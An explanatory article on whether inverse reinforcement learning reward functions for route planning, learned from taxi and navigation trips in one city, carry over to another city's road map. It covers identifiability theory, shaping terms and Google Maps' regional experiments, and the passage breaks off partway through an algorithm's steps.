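# Do reward functions learned on one city's map work in another city?

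## Reward functions on road maps and what it means for one to generalize

In route planning and automated driving, a reward function is a rule that scores each step of a trip, so that the best route or behaviour has the highest total. A step may be a stretch of road, a turn at a junction or a manoeuvre such as a lane change. Engineers can write the rule by hand, for example by subtracting one point for every second of travel. They can also use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a rule that would explain demonstrations, which are recorded trips or drives by people. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

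The demonstrations usually come from one city. A navigation company might have a million trips from the source city, where it learned its reward, and few or none from the target city. Using the reward in the target city without training on any local data is called zero-shot transfer. Whether this can work depends largely on the form of the reward and on what it is used for in the target city.

### The road map as a decision process

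Most work treats driving as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone making a series of choices. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists the standard parts: states, actions, a rule for which state follows each action, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that matters for what comes next.

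A road graph, which is a map stored as road segments and the permitted moves between them, fits this form. Each segment is a state, and each permitted move is an action that leads with certainty to the next segment. The destination is an end state, where the trip stops and no further reward is added. Because driving takes time, fuel and effort, almost every reward on a road is negative, so it is often easier to use costs. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped, and the best route has the lowest total cost.

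Each destination defines a slightly different decision process because the end state changes. The classic models give a road segment the same reward whatever the destination, so researchers can learn one reward from trips to thousands of places. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, relax this assumption for taxis in Shanghai. Their reward also depends on the remaining distance and number of turns, because drivers may choose differently near the end of a trip. They describe actions by eight turning directions instead of by the name of the next segment, which matters for transfer because turning directions, unlike segment names, are shared across cities.

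### Learning a reward from trips

If drivers always took the best route, IRL would only need a reward under which every recorded trip is optimal. Real drivers disagree with one another and make mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving every route a probability:

P(route) = exp(total reward of the route) / sum of exp(total reward) over all routes between the same two points

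If two routes have costs of 5 and 6, their weights are exp(−5) and exp(−6), so the lower-cost route gets 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of trips, and the other gets about 27%. These shares depend only on the difference between the costs, so costs of 105 and 106 would give the same split. Multiplying the original costs by 10, to 50 and 60, keeps the routes in the same order but gives the lower-cost one more than 99.99% of trips. A learned reward therefore reflects both the trade-offs drivers make and how consistently they act on them.

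The formula follows from a requirement about features, the measurable properties of a route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxi data, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A good model's routes between the same endpoints should, on average, have the same totals. Many absurd models would also match these totals, including one that drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles on one trip and avoids interstates on all the others. The principle of maximum entropy selects the matching model that spreads its probability most evenly and so adds no further preferences. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, that model is the exponential formula above.

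To fit the reward function, the algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes how much of each feature the model expects in the trips. It raises the penalty on features that the model uses more than the observed trips do, lowers the penalty on those it uses less, and repeats until the totals match. On a road graph, this search can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one, although many different reward functions can still explain the same trips.

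Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe maximum causal entropy IRL, a successor to maximum entropy IRL, as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. The difference between the two matters when actions have uncertain outcomes, so it does not matter on a road graph, where the outcome of each turn is certain. Transport planners separately developed a model they call recursive logit. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, show that, under stated assumptions, this model uses the same recursion as maximum entropy IRL.

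### The Pittsburgh taxis

Learned routing rewards began with 2008 work by Ziebart and colleagues, which used data from a single city, Pittsburgh. They put GPS loggers in the cabs of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks and recorded over 100,000 miles of driving. They matched the traces to a road graph of more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 turns, then cut them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

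Given only the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took. A rule that always picks the fastest route, with speeds estimated from the class of road, reached 72.38%. The share of trips where at least 90% of the distance matched was 52.98% for the model and 43.12% for the rule. Learning a reward therefore improved matched distance by about six points in the city where it was learned, a real but fairly slim gain. A reward that lost more than those six points in another city would do worse than the fastest-route rule, which needs no demonstrations.

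In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues also write that their model can "generalize to previously un-encountered road networks" because it is a formula over road properties. They argued this from the form of the model and did not test it in another city, since every trip in their test set was in or around Pittsburgh.

### Rewards on features and rewards on segments

The argument holds only for feature-based rewards, which score a road segment from properties such as travel time or road type and so can be evaluated on any map that records those properties. A per-segment reward has a separate parameter for each stretch of road. It can capture things that no feature describes, such as a street that locals avoid for reasons the map does not record, but its parameters do not apply to another map.

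Practical systems often combine feature weights with a separate term for each road segment. The model in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* learns how much drivers like combinations of road features "rather than the driver's affinity for particular roads", but it also has a free term for each segment to cover whatever the features miss. It matched 82.6% of route distance, against 72.5% for a fastest-route rule. It is hard to tell how much the segment terms contributed to the improvement on the earlier 78.79%, because this model also trained on four fifths of the trips instead of one fifth and used time of day and live traffic reports. Any part that came from the segment terms would not transfer from Pittsburgh to another city. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) uses the same combination at a much larger scale, with 360 million segment parameters that, among other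 things, corrected for a Nottingham road the map wrongly marked as private.

### Why a reward was expected to travel

A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations directly, without first learning a reward. Both a reward and a policy can reproduce the trips in the data, so the argument for preferring a reward depends on how well each works when the map changes.

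The mathematics makes the difference plain. To turn the route formula into turn-by-turn choices, one computes for each segment s a value V(s), which sums up how good the remaining options are:

V(s) = log of the sum, over the turns at s, of exp(reward of the turn + V(next segment))

The probability of a turn is then exp(reward of the turn + V(next segment) − V(s)). The reward is local, but the values depend on the destination and on every road between here and there. If a city opens a new bridge, the values change on segments miles away and the policy changes with them, while the reward of each old segment stays the same. Recomputing the values gives the new policy without any new demonstrations. In the earlier example, adding a third route with a cost of 5 would give it 42% of trips, leave 42% for the previously preferred route and reduce the share of the route with a cost of 6 to 16%. Another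 city is the extreme case, in which every segment is new.

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a policy unusable, whereas a reward may only need to be extended to the new states. Transport planners had a similar hope much earlier. According to *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* (2021), Richards and Ben-Akiva argued in 1975 that a true model of behaviour should predict for other populations and places without any change to its coefficients. Planners have since distinguished four things that might carry over: the theory of behaviour, the structure of the model, the choice of variables, and the parameter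 values. Using a learned reward in another city with its weights unchanged assumes that all four do.

How much better a reward does than a policy depends on the policy. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* includes a crude policy that predicts the next turn from what drivers did before at the same junction. It got 86.2% of turns right, against 93.2% for the learned cost, but its whole routes matched only about 62% of the distance, ten points below the fastest-route rule. It can only guess at junctions absent from its records, which in a new city means every junction. A policy that uses features instead of junction names is harder to beat. Zhao and Liang trained two of these on the Shanghai taxi trips, and their reward-learning model beat both on every measure, though they say its margin over the stronger one was not large. Their test covered destinations absent from the training data, all within one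 district-sized network of 712 segments. They call a reward "arguably more generalizable" than a policy, and the hedge seems right given that they tested in only one city.

### What counts as success in the target city

People who ask whether a reward generalizes may have any of three questions in mind.

A reward function learned in one city can generalize to another in two senses. It can assign the right probabilities to the routes people there take, which matters to a traffic planner who needs to know how many cars will use a street. It can also work for planning, so that when software picks the best route under the imported reward, local people would choose that route too. Route-planning software makes the same choice between two routes whether their costs are 5 and 6 or 50 and 60, but the two sets of costs predict very different probabilities. If drivers in the target city are less consistent,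 the imported reward could therefore pick the right route and still get the probabilities wrong. Good recommendations are also harder to verify than good predictions. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recommend routes but tested predictions instead for this reason.

The remaining question is whether an automated vehicle trained on the imported reward drives well in the target city. The vehicle also relies on a perception system, a map and a policy, any of which may fail on unfamiliar streets even if the reward is sound. A drop in driving quality between two cities is therefore weak evidence about the reward unless the experimenters held the other parts fixed.

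For all three, the natural measure is the transfer gap, which is the score of a locally trained system minus the score of the imported one, both measured in the target city. Comparing the imported reward's scores in its home and target cities would require no local training, but the difference would also reflect how predictable traffic is in each city. Where a dense grid offers a dozen nearly equal routes, even a perfect model of local drivers will often predict the wrong one, so the score can drop even if the reward transfers well.

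A fair test compares the imported reward with two baselines, a reward learned locally and a plain fastest-route rule. Suppose the local reward matches 79% of route distance, the imported one 76% and the fastest-route rule 72%. The transfer gap is three points, and the imported reward has kept four of the seven points that local learning could add. If the fastest-route rule had also scored 76%, the gap would still be three points, but the imported reward would have added nothing. The local reward must have the same features and enough trips to learn from, or the gap will look small because the local baseline is weak. Tran and colleagues ask for comparable data and tuning, and for studies to include the cases where transfer does harm.

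The choice of trips also affects the measured transfer gap. Zhao and Liang left out trips of fewer than 15 segments because they found that about 80% of drivers took the shortest path on them and all models did about equally well. A test made up mostly of such trips would show almost no transfer gap, even for a bad reward.

### What can differ between two cities

The two cities may have different mixes of roads. A city with few motorways gives little information about how drivers weigh them. If it has no toll roads, the observed and expected counts of toll miles are both zero, so fitting never moves the toll weight from its initial value. The learned reward may describe drivers well on the kinds of road in the source data and be close to arbitrary on the rest. More varied source data would help with this problem, which can arise even when drivers in both cities want exactly the same things.

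Features with the same name can also mean different things in different cities. The Pittsburgh model adds a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each segment, which discourages routes made of many short roads. If another city's map divides the same length of street into 20 segments instead of 10, the penalty grows by 14 seconds, even though the street is no different for the driver. Labels such as "major street" can cause the same problem when mapmakers apply them by different standards. Fixing these problems means changing the map or the definition of the feature.

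Finally, drivers' preferences can differ between cities. They vary widely even within one city. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh to choose among seven routes between two familiar points, no route got more than eight votes in any of six situations, such as rush hour or after snow, and only six students chose the same route every time. A reward function fitted to taxi drivers averages the preferences of one occupation in one city. If drivers in the target city mind left turns less or delays more, the learned weights are wrong for them, and can be corrected only with data on local people's trips or their answers about route preferences.

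A transfer gap alone is not enough to identify which of these changes caused it. A good fit in the source city also does not show that the reward represents preferences. Tran and colleagues list six things a detour around a tolled road might reflect: sensitivity to the price, a school-run deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS trace, or congestion from other travellers. A flexible reward can represent all six as a dislike of that kind of road. Price sensitivity might well hold in the next city, but there is no reason to expect the gap in the GPS trace to recur there.

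## When theory says a learned reward carries over to a new road network

Even if drivers in two cities had identical preferences and chose routes exactly as the maximum entropy formula predicts, trips in the first city would fit many different reward functions, and some of these would give bad routes in the second. A reward function is identifiable if the observed behaviour is enough to single it out. In inverse reinforcement learning it almost never is, so transfer depends on which differences between the reward functions that fit lead to bad routes on a new map.

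When a reward is a weighted sum of features, two sets of weights predict the same trips in a city if the difference between them adds the same amount to every route between the same two points. No number of trips in that city can show which set is right. A learned reward is safe to use in another city if any two sets of weights that predict the same trips in the source city also do so in the target city. Otherwise, the fitting algorithm's choice among those sets depends on something unrelated to drivers, and it may be wrong for the new streets.

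### Net climb, an ambiguity that does no harm

A reward might include net climb, the metres gained minus the metres lost. If a trip starts at an elevation of 100 metres and ends at 130, net climb is 30 metres on every route. One route might rise steadily, while another crosses a hill that peaks at 180 metres, gaining 80 metres and then losing 50. Whatever the weight on net climb, it shifts every route's total equally and cancels out of the route probabilities. The weight therefore can't be learned from trips, but a planner doesn't need it in any city. Total ascent is 30 metres on the first route and 80 on the second, so a planner does need its weight, which can be learned from drivers' choices.

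Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. In the example, Φ is elevation. With γ = 1, as in ordinary route planning, the intermediate terms cancel and the additions along a route sum to Φ(destination) − Φ(origin), which is the same for all routes between those two points.

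Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best behavior without further assumptions about the environment. Fixing a particular street plan is such an assumption. Other changes to the reward can leave the best routes in that city the same but may alter them in another city.

Even potential shaping is harmless only while the discount factor stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an agent that can reach its goal directly or through an intermediate state. Suppose a shaping term adds 90 for entering that state and subtracts 100 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the detour gains 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the term has no effect. With γ = 0.8, the detour gains 90 − 80 = 10, and a larger term would gain proportionally more. This matters little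 for route planners, which do not usually discount, but it could affect a driving system retrained with a different discount factor.

### Shaping terms attached to actions

A shaping term can cause problems when the learned reward attaches it to an action that leads somewhere different in the new city. For example, a reward learned in a city with a perfectly regular grid might include a penalty of 3 for each block driven north and a bonus of 3 for each block driven south. The number of northbound blocks minus the number of southbound blocks is the same for every route between two given points, so this term is potential shaping, with Φ determined by how far north the driver is. Fitting can therefore leave the term at any value.

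In the target city, two streets run north to the same square, one with four long blocks and the other with nine short ones. The imported term adds a penalty of 12 to the first street and 27 to the second. With a difference of 15, the route formula would predict almost no drivers on the second street, although drivers in neither city care about the number of northbound blocks.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn rewards free of leftover shaping terms. They call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered, meaning the rules for where each action leads. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from those of a learning agent. The classifier's score is the sum of a reward term and a separate shaping term,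 γh(s′) − h(s), meant to absorb any potential. The method transfers only the reward term to the new environment. The guarantee that this term is disentangled requires that it depend on the current state alone, and that the dynamics meet a condition called decomposability, which ties the potentials of all the states together.

A road graph with segments as states does not meet that condition. All the exits from a junction must share one potential, but the potential at one junction does not constrain the potential at the next. The state-only restriction that helps a robot in a maze therefore does not protect against the northbound penalty here. If each block is a state, "northbound" is a property of the state, so a reward that depends only on the current state can still include the penalty.

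### Features that move together

Ordinary penalties on distance and junctions can create harmful ambiguity. Suppose a city's grid has 10 junctions per kilometre. One reward subtracts 10 per kilometre. Another subtracts 2 per kilometre plus 0.8 per junction, which also comes to 10 per kilometre. Every route in the city has the same total under both rewards, so they fit any set of trips there equally well.

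The target city has irregular streets. Route X is 2.0 km long with 5 junctions, and route Y is 1.6 km long with 16.

| Reward | Route X | Route Y | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per km | 20 | 16 | Y |
| 2 per km plus 0.8 per junction | 8 | 16 | X |

Both rewards also give confident predictions. If these are the only two routes, the first predicts that 98% of drivers will take Y, and the second predicts that more than 99.9% will take X.

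Like these two, any reward with a penalty of b per junction and 10 − 10b per kilometre fits the source city. Route Y's total penalty is always 16, because it has 10 junctions per kilometre, as the source city's streets do. Route X's total is 20 − 15b, which falls from 20 when b = 0 to 5 when b = 1. The rewards that fit the source city therefore disagree only on roads with a different number of junctions per kilometre.

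Even the choice of units can determine which member of the family the algorithm returns. Suppose both weights start at zero and each step changes a weight in proportion to the mismatch in its feature. If the map gives lengths in kilometres, fitting ends at about 0.1 per kilometre and 0.99 per junction, and the planner picks X. If the map gives lengths in metres, the length weight moves much faster, fitting ends very close to 10 per kilometre and zero per junction, and the planner picks Y. Tests in the source city would not distinguish the two versions.

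No real city is perfectly regular, so in practice the two weights can be separated, but with difficulty. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this difficulty using curvature, a measure of how much the best behaviour changes when the reward changes in a given direction. A few demonstrations are enough to identify the reward in directions where the curvature is large, but no number is enough where it is zero. On a road graph, the curvature depends on how much a combination of features varies between the routes that drivers might take. In the regular grid, the number of junctions minus ten times the number of kilometres is zero on every route, so this combination has no curvature. If a few streets depart from the pattern, the curvature is small but positive, and separating the two weights takes a great many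 trips.

### Roads the source city does not have

If the source city has no toll roads, training leaves the toll weight at its initial value. If that value is zero, the planner will treat tolls as free in the target city. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues studied this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for rewards that engineers write by hand. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target and expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she rewards speed and penalises grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it.

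Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, and to interpret it in the light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that she is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in that training environment. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights w:

P(w, given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

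Here φ is the feature totals that the robot collects on average when it follows the written reward in training, and β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Z(w) corrects for how well other rewards she might have written would have done. Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every such reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one approximation, which uses maximum entropy IRL, the robot computes how it would behave under the written reward, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. The same reasoning applies to a reward learned from trips, with real demonstrations in place of the computed ones.

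The training environment contains no lava, so every lava weight explains the written reward equally well, and the probabilities for that weight don't change. The robot then plans cautiously by sampling possible weights and choosing the path whose worst result under those weights is best. Some of the sampled weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

The experiments used small simulated grids, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in the test. When the robot had a direct indicator for each terrain type, cautious planning reliably kept it out of the lava. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava label. All the methods did much worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target. A vehicle whose perception system gives an unfamiliar road surface a familiar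 label would have the same problem, and accounting for uncertainty about the reward weights would help little.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested correlated features. Two sensors gave the same terrain readings in training but different readings for some cells later. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors marked, while a robot that took the reward literally went to the cells that only one sensor marked as a target.

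The same kind of planning can be applied to routes X and Y. Across the compatible rewards, from b = 0 to b = 1, route X has a cost of at most 20 and route Y always has a cost of 16, so the cautious choice is Y. Cautious planning therefore selects the road that resembles those in the original city, even though X has the lower cost for every b above 0.27, which is nearly three quarters of the range.

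The result also depends on the reference point for judging a bad outcome. If the planner measures outcomes relative to route X, Y could be up to 11 worse, so the cautious choice becomes X. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about this. In their tests, average behaviour in training worked best as the reference, which gives Y in this example. They also point out that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. Similarly, a cautious route planner might avoid an excellent tunnel because the source city had none. Caution also doesn't help predict traffic, because local drivers already know what they think of their own tunnels and tolls.

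### Guarantees from a single source environment

Most formal results assume that a new environment has the same states and actions but different dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 52) that for any change in the dynamics, however small, two rewards exist that explain the source behaviour equally well but have different optimal policies in the target. This holds for the standard models of behaviour, including maximum causal entropy. They also prove that the ambiguity can be as large as their measure of distance between rewards allows, even if the dynamics change in only one state.

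They illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives some of these landing points positive values and others negative values, so that moving right averages 1. Another assigns different values with the same average. The two are equivalent on the slippery grid. When the floor is dry and each move has a single outcome, the agent goes right under one reward function and left under the other.

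Theorem 52 is a worst-case result about rewards that can give any value to any combination of state, action and next state. On a road graph, each turn always leads to the same next segment, so there is no averaging over outcomes, and the reward is free to vary only on moves that were impossible in the source network. If a new bridge lets drivers go from one segment to another for the first time, an unrestricted reward can give that move any value. A feature-based reward cannot, because it values the bridge by its length and speed limit, using weights learned from other roads. The theorem is a strong argument against unrestricted rewards but leaves the feature-based case open.

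Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train a policy for another car in another city. They prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers, with limited error, to environments close enough to the source. They measure closeness by the angles between the sets of shaping terms that are invisible in each environment. The limit on the error grows with the square of the sine of the largest angle.

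"Close" is a demanding condition on a road map. The paper also gives an upper bound on the sine of that angle. Consider a network the size of the one Zhao and Liang used in Shanghai, with 712 segments and eight turning directions, and a discount factor of 0.9. If a single turn leads to a different segment, the bound is about 120. A sine cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. The result is better suited to gradual changes, such as a slightly more slippery surface, than to a closed street, let alone another city.

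Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion about a single source. They argue that adversarial IRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P is the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The true probabilities are usually unknown, so they model them as random, with every state able to lead to every other. Using random matrix theory, they show that the condition then holds with high probability as the number of states grows. They conclude that poor transfer in practice comes from noise in the reinforcement learning algorithm, and recommend one algorithm for learning the reward and another for using it.

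Neither half of the argument fits a road network. In the Pittsburgh road graph, a segment leads to about three others, whereas the random model lets it lead to all of them. Zhang and colleagues allow for obstacles, but only around a small number of states. The rank condition is also too weak to guarantee transfer. An ordinary street network satisfies it if drivers can get from every segment to every other, yet the northbound penalty can still be hidden in a state-only reward on that network.

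### Learning from two different environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove ambiguity about the reward, because they may reveal a shaping term that cannot be detected from demonstrations in the first. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general framework for explaining why combining data from several tasks helps.

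Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when observing experts in two environments is enough to identify their shared reward. A single expert's policy leaves one degree of freedom per state, because some reward fits any choice of state values. With two experts, the rewards inferred from their policies must match for every state and action. This gives a system of linear equations in 2|S| unknown values, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. The matrix depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so researchers can check the condition before collecting demonstrations. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was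 always 35, so the condition held.

The leftover constant can affect the best route because a trip stops at its destination. In a process that runs forever, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the best policy. On a trip, adding 1 to the cost of every segment can change the best route, because it acts like the fixed penalty per segment in the Pittsburgh model. Setting the reward of the end state to zero determines the constant.

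Rolland and colleagues also prove a negative result that applies to driving. If some part of the state changes without regard to the agent or to the rest of the state, as the weather does, then no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward. A learned reward can still transfer to a particular target under a weaker condition, that watching an expert there would add nothing to what the earlier experts revealed. In a simulated grid with wind, experts from four wind patterns were enough to plan optimally under new ones, although the reward stayed ambiguous. Restricting the reward to a few features can also make transfer possible. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify an unrestricted reward. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could recover it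 exactly.

These conditions assume perfect knowledge of each expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with only a finite set of demonstrations, a learned reward can fail to transfer even when the conditions hold. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and in both source environments the actions have almost no influence on what happens next. The rank condition holds, but the exact opposite of the true reward also makes both experts look nearly optimal, since no behaviour could have made much difference. In a third environment where actions do matter, this opposite reward produces bad behaviour.

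The paper replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle between the two source environments, again computed from their invisible shaping terms. The bound on the error in any new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the second-smallest such angle (the smallest is always zero). Reducing θ from 60 degrees to 2 degrees makes the bound about 800 times larger. The other constants are also very large. For maximum entropy models, one factor is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), which is nearly 17 million for four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. These are worst-case figures. In the paper's simulations, rewards learned under north and east winds transferred better to other conditions when the wind was stronger, which made the two sources differ more.

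The grid example shows the same effect. Suppose drivers' true costs are 2 per kilometre and 0.8 per junction, and a second source city has 4 junctions per kilometre. Trips there imply a cost of 5.2 per kilometre, against 10 in the first city, which has 6 more junctions per kilometre. Dividing the gap of 4.8 by 6 gives the correct cost of 0.8 per junction. An error of 0.3 in the second city's cost per kilometre would shift that result by only 0.05. Now suppose the second city has 9.5 junctions per kilometre, only 0.5 fewer than the first. The rank condition still holds, but the same error would shift the cost per junction by 0.6. The estimate could then be 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the planner would choose Y where drivers prefer X.

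This calculation assumes that drivers in both cities are equally consistent. If those in the second city make the same trade-offs but act on them half as consistently, the penalty inferred from their trips will be 2.6 per kilometre instead of 5.2. Combining the two cities then gives penalties of 1.23 per junction and minus 2.33 per kilometre, so the learned reward favours longer drives. The theorems avoid this error by assuming that the level of consistency is known. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong assumption about consistency is harmless with data from one environment, because it does not change how the learned reward ranks policies there. The same mistake is serious when researchers pool data from environments with different levels of consistency.

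### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If a second environment helps only when it differs in the right way, it should be chosen deliberately. Villin and colleagues propose a procedure in which the learner first collects demonstrations from each available environment in turn. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information in the directions where the reward is still uncertain. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and prove that the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

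For an environment outside the available set, the error has one part that shrinks with more demonstrations and another that does not. The second part comes from feature combinations that matter in the new environment but cannot be detected in any of the available ones. In the regular grid, a million extra trips would improve the estimate of 10 per kilometre but would not show how much of it is due to junctions.

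In tests on 100 random mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The active procedure often chose mazes that had no solution. The simulated expert couldn't reach any goal in these mazes, so it wandered evenly, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares.

Another of their experiments shows that a reward learned from a single environment can transfer worse than plain imitation, contrary to the belief that rewards transfer better than policies. They trained several methods on randomly generated environments and measured each method's worst loss over 1,000 new ones, in hundredths of a unit of reward. With a diverse set of ten training environments, the actively learned reward had a loss of 2.86. IRL restricted to one of those environments had a loss of 18.18, compared with 15.05 for a fixed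 policy copied from the expert in one environment. In a second, more uneven set of environments, the losses were 24.36 for single-environment IRL and 20.01 for the copied policy. These rewards used one-hot features for states and actions, so they are closer to per-segment rewards than to rewards on travel time and road type. With shared features, the reward might well have done better.

### When the states themselves are new

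All of these results assume that the environments share a set of states. This holds when a robot's floor becomes slippery or a city changes its one-way system, but not when a reward is transferred between two cities, because they have no road segments in common.

Most of the theorems would still not apply if both cities were put on a single map to give them a shared set of states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, for example, require every state to have some minimum chance of being visited under every policy, and a Pittsburgh taxi never visits the other city. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study transfer from one source to one known target. The usual method estimates the source reward first and then plans with it, which passes errors on to the target. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together,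 which removes the main effect of one kind of source error, and they confirmed the advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment. But according to Villin and colleagues, this method's guarantee requires source data that cover the states and actions that matter in the target.

The framework of Villin and colleagues fits the combined map best because it does not require visits to every state, allows environments to differ only in where trips begin, and lets features link the two halves. A trip that starts in Pittsburgh is informative about a street elsewhere to the extent that the street shares features with streets in Pittsburgh. With some adjustments for destinations, their result on unseen environments gives much the same condition as the test for invisible differences. As trips accumulate, the reward learned in the source city approaches the best possible one, except for an error from feature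 combinations that vary between routes in the target city but not in the source city.

An engineer can check part of this without any trips from the target city, by using its map to find pairs of plausible routes and compute how their features differ. If the same kinds of difference are common between routes in the source city, the trips recorded there already provide evidence about the relevant trade-offs. If many pairs of routes in the target city resemble X and Y, where one route has fewer junctions but is longer, and the source city has no such pairs, the learned reward's ranking of those routes is close to arbitrary.

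The check can reveal ambiguity among the features in the reward, but it cannot detect a missing feature. Rolland and colleagues correctly point out that a reward with fewer features is easier to identify, but the identified reward can still be wrong. If the engineer in the regular grid makes the reward depend on distance alone, the trips determine its single weight uniquely as 10 per kilometre, and the fit is perfect. But if drivers' real costs are 2 per kilometre and 0.8 per junction, route Y still ranks best under this reward in the target city, while drivers there would take route X. The theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the true reward is among the candidates. The engineer would discover the mistake only by observing drivers in the target city.

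## Routing rewards tested outside the region where they were learned

Google records navigation trips around the world, so it can learn a reward in one region and test it on drivers in another. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports such a test for five regions. The paper is mainly about computation and covers the test in one small grid of numbers and a few sentences, but this is the most direct evidence on whether a learned routing reward works on another city's map.

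### A separate reward for each region

The Google team trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million, all from two weeks of turn-by-turn navigation in the app. They removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. The average drive covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments. The worldwide road graph has 200 million states, and its features include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type.

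A graph of that size does not fit in a processor's fast memory, so the team divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each. A trip in Nottingham therefore affects only the Nottingham reward. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that a region cannot be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the method has to consider every reasonable route between the two ends of a trip. The division also produced rewards that each reflect one region's drivers, which a transfer test needs.

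The team compared three forms of reward. The linear form is a weighted sum of features, with 3,900 parameters across all regions. The neural form passes the features through a small neural network and has 144,000 parameters. The per-segment form has 360 million, one for each permitted move in the road graph, and a penalty keeps each one near zero unless the trip data strongly support another value. Only the linear and neural forms can be used on another region's map. In every region, training started from the same hand-tuned baseline of predicted travel time plus penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

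### The learning algorithm

Maximum entropy IRL is slow on large maps because every update has to sum over all the routes to a destination. The team's alternative, receding horizon inverse planning, considers many options for the next H turns and only the best route after that. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

1. Use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the highest total reward from every segment s to the trip's destination. Call this v₀(s).
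2. Update the values H times, with vₕ(s) = log of the sum, over the turns at s, of exp(reward of the turn + vₕ₋₁(next segment)). Each round brings in alternatives one turn further ahead.
3. Convert the final values into a probability for each turn.
4. From every segment on the driver's route, simulate H turns using these probabilities, then follow the best route to the destination. Count how often each turn occurs.
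5. Repeat the simulation, but make the first turn from each segment the one the driver took.
6. Adjust the parameters to raise the reward of turns that are more common in step 5 than in step 4, and to lower the reward of those that are less common.

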